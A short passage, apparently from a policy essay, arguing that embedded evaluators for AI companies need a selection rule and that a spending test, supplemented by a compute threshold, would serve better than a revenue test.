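A small start-up could not reasonably host six evaluators, and there would not be enough evaluators for every company. Embedded review therefore still needs a rule for choosing companies, and a spending test would work better than a revenue test. A compute threshold could add smaller companies that train unusually large models. Mistakes in counting retraining would then matter less, because the count would decide only which companies to supervise, and the evaluators inside those companies would follow the models.
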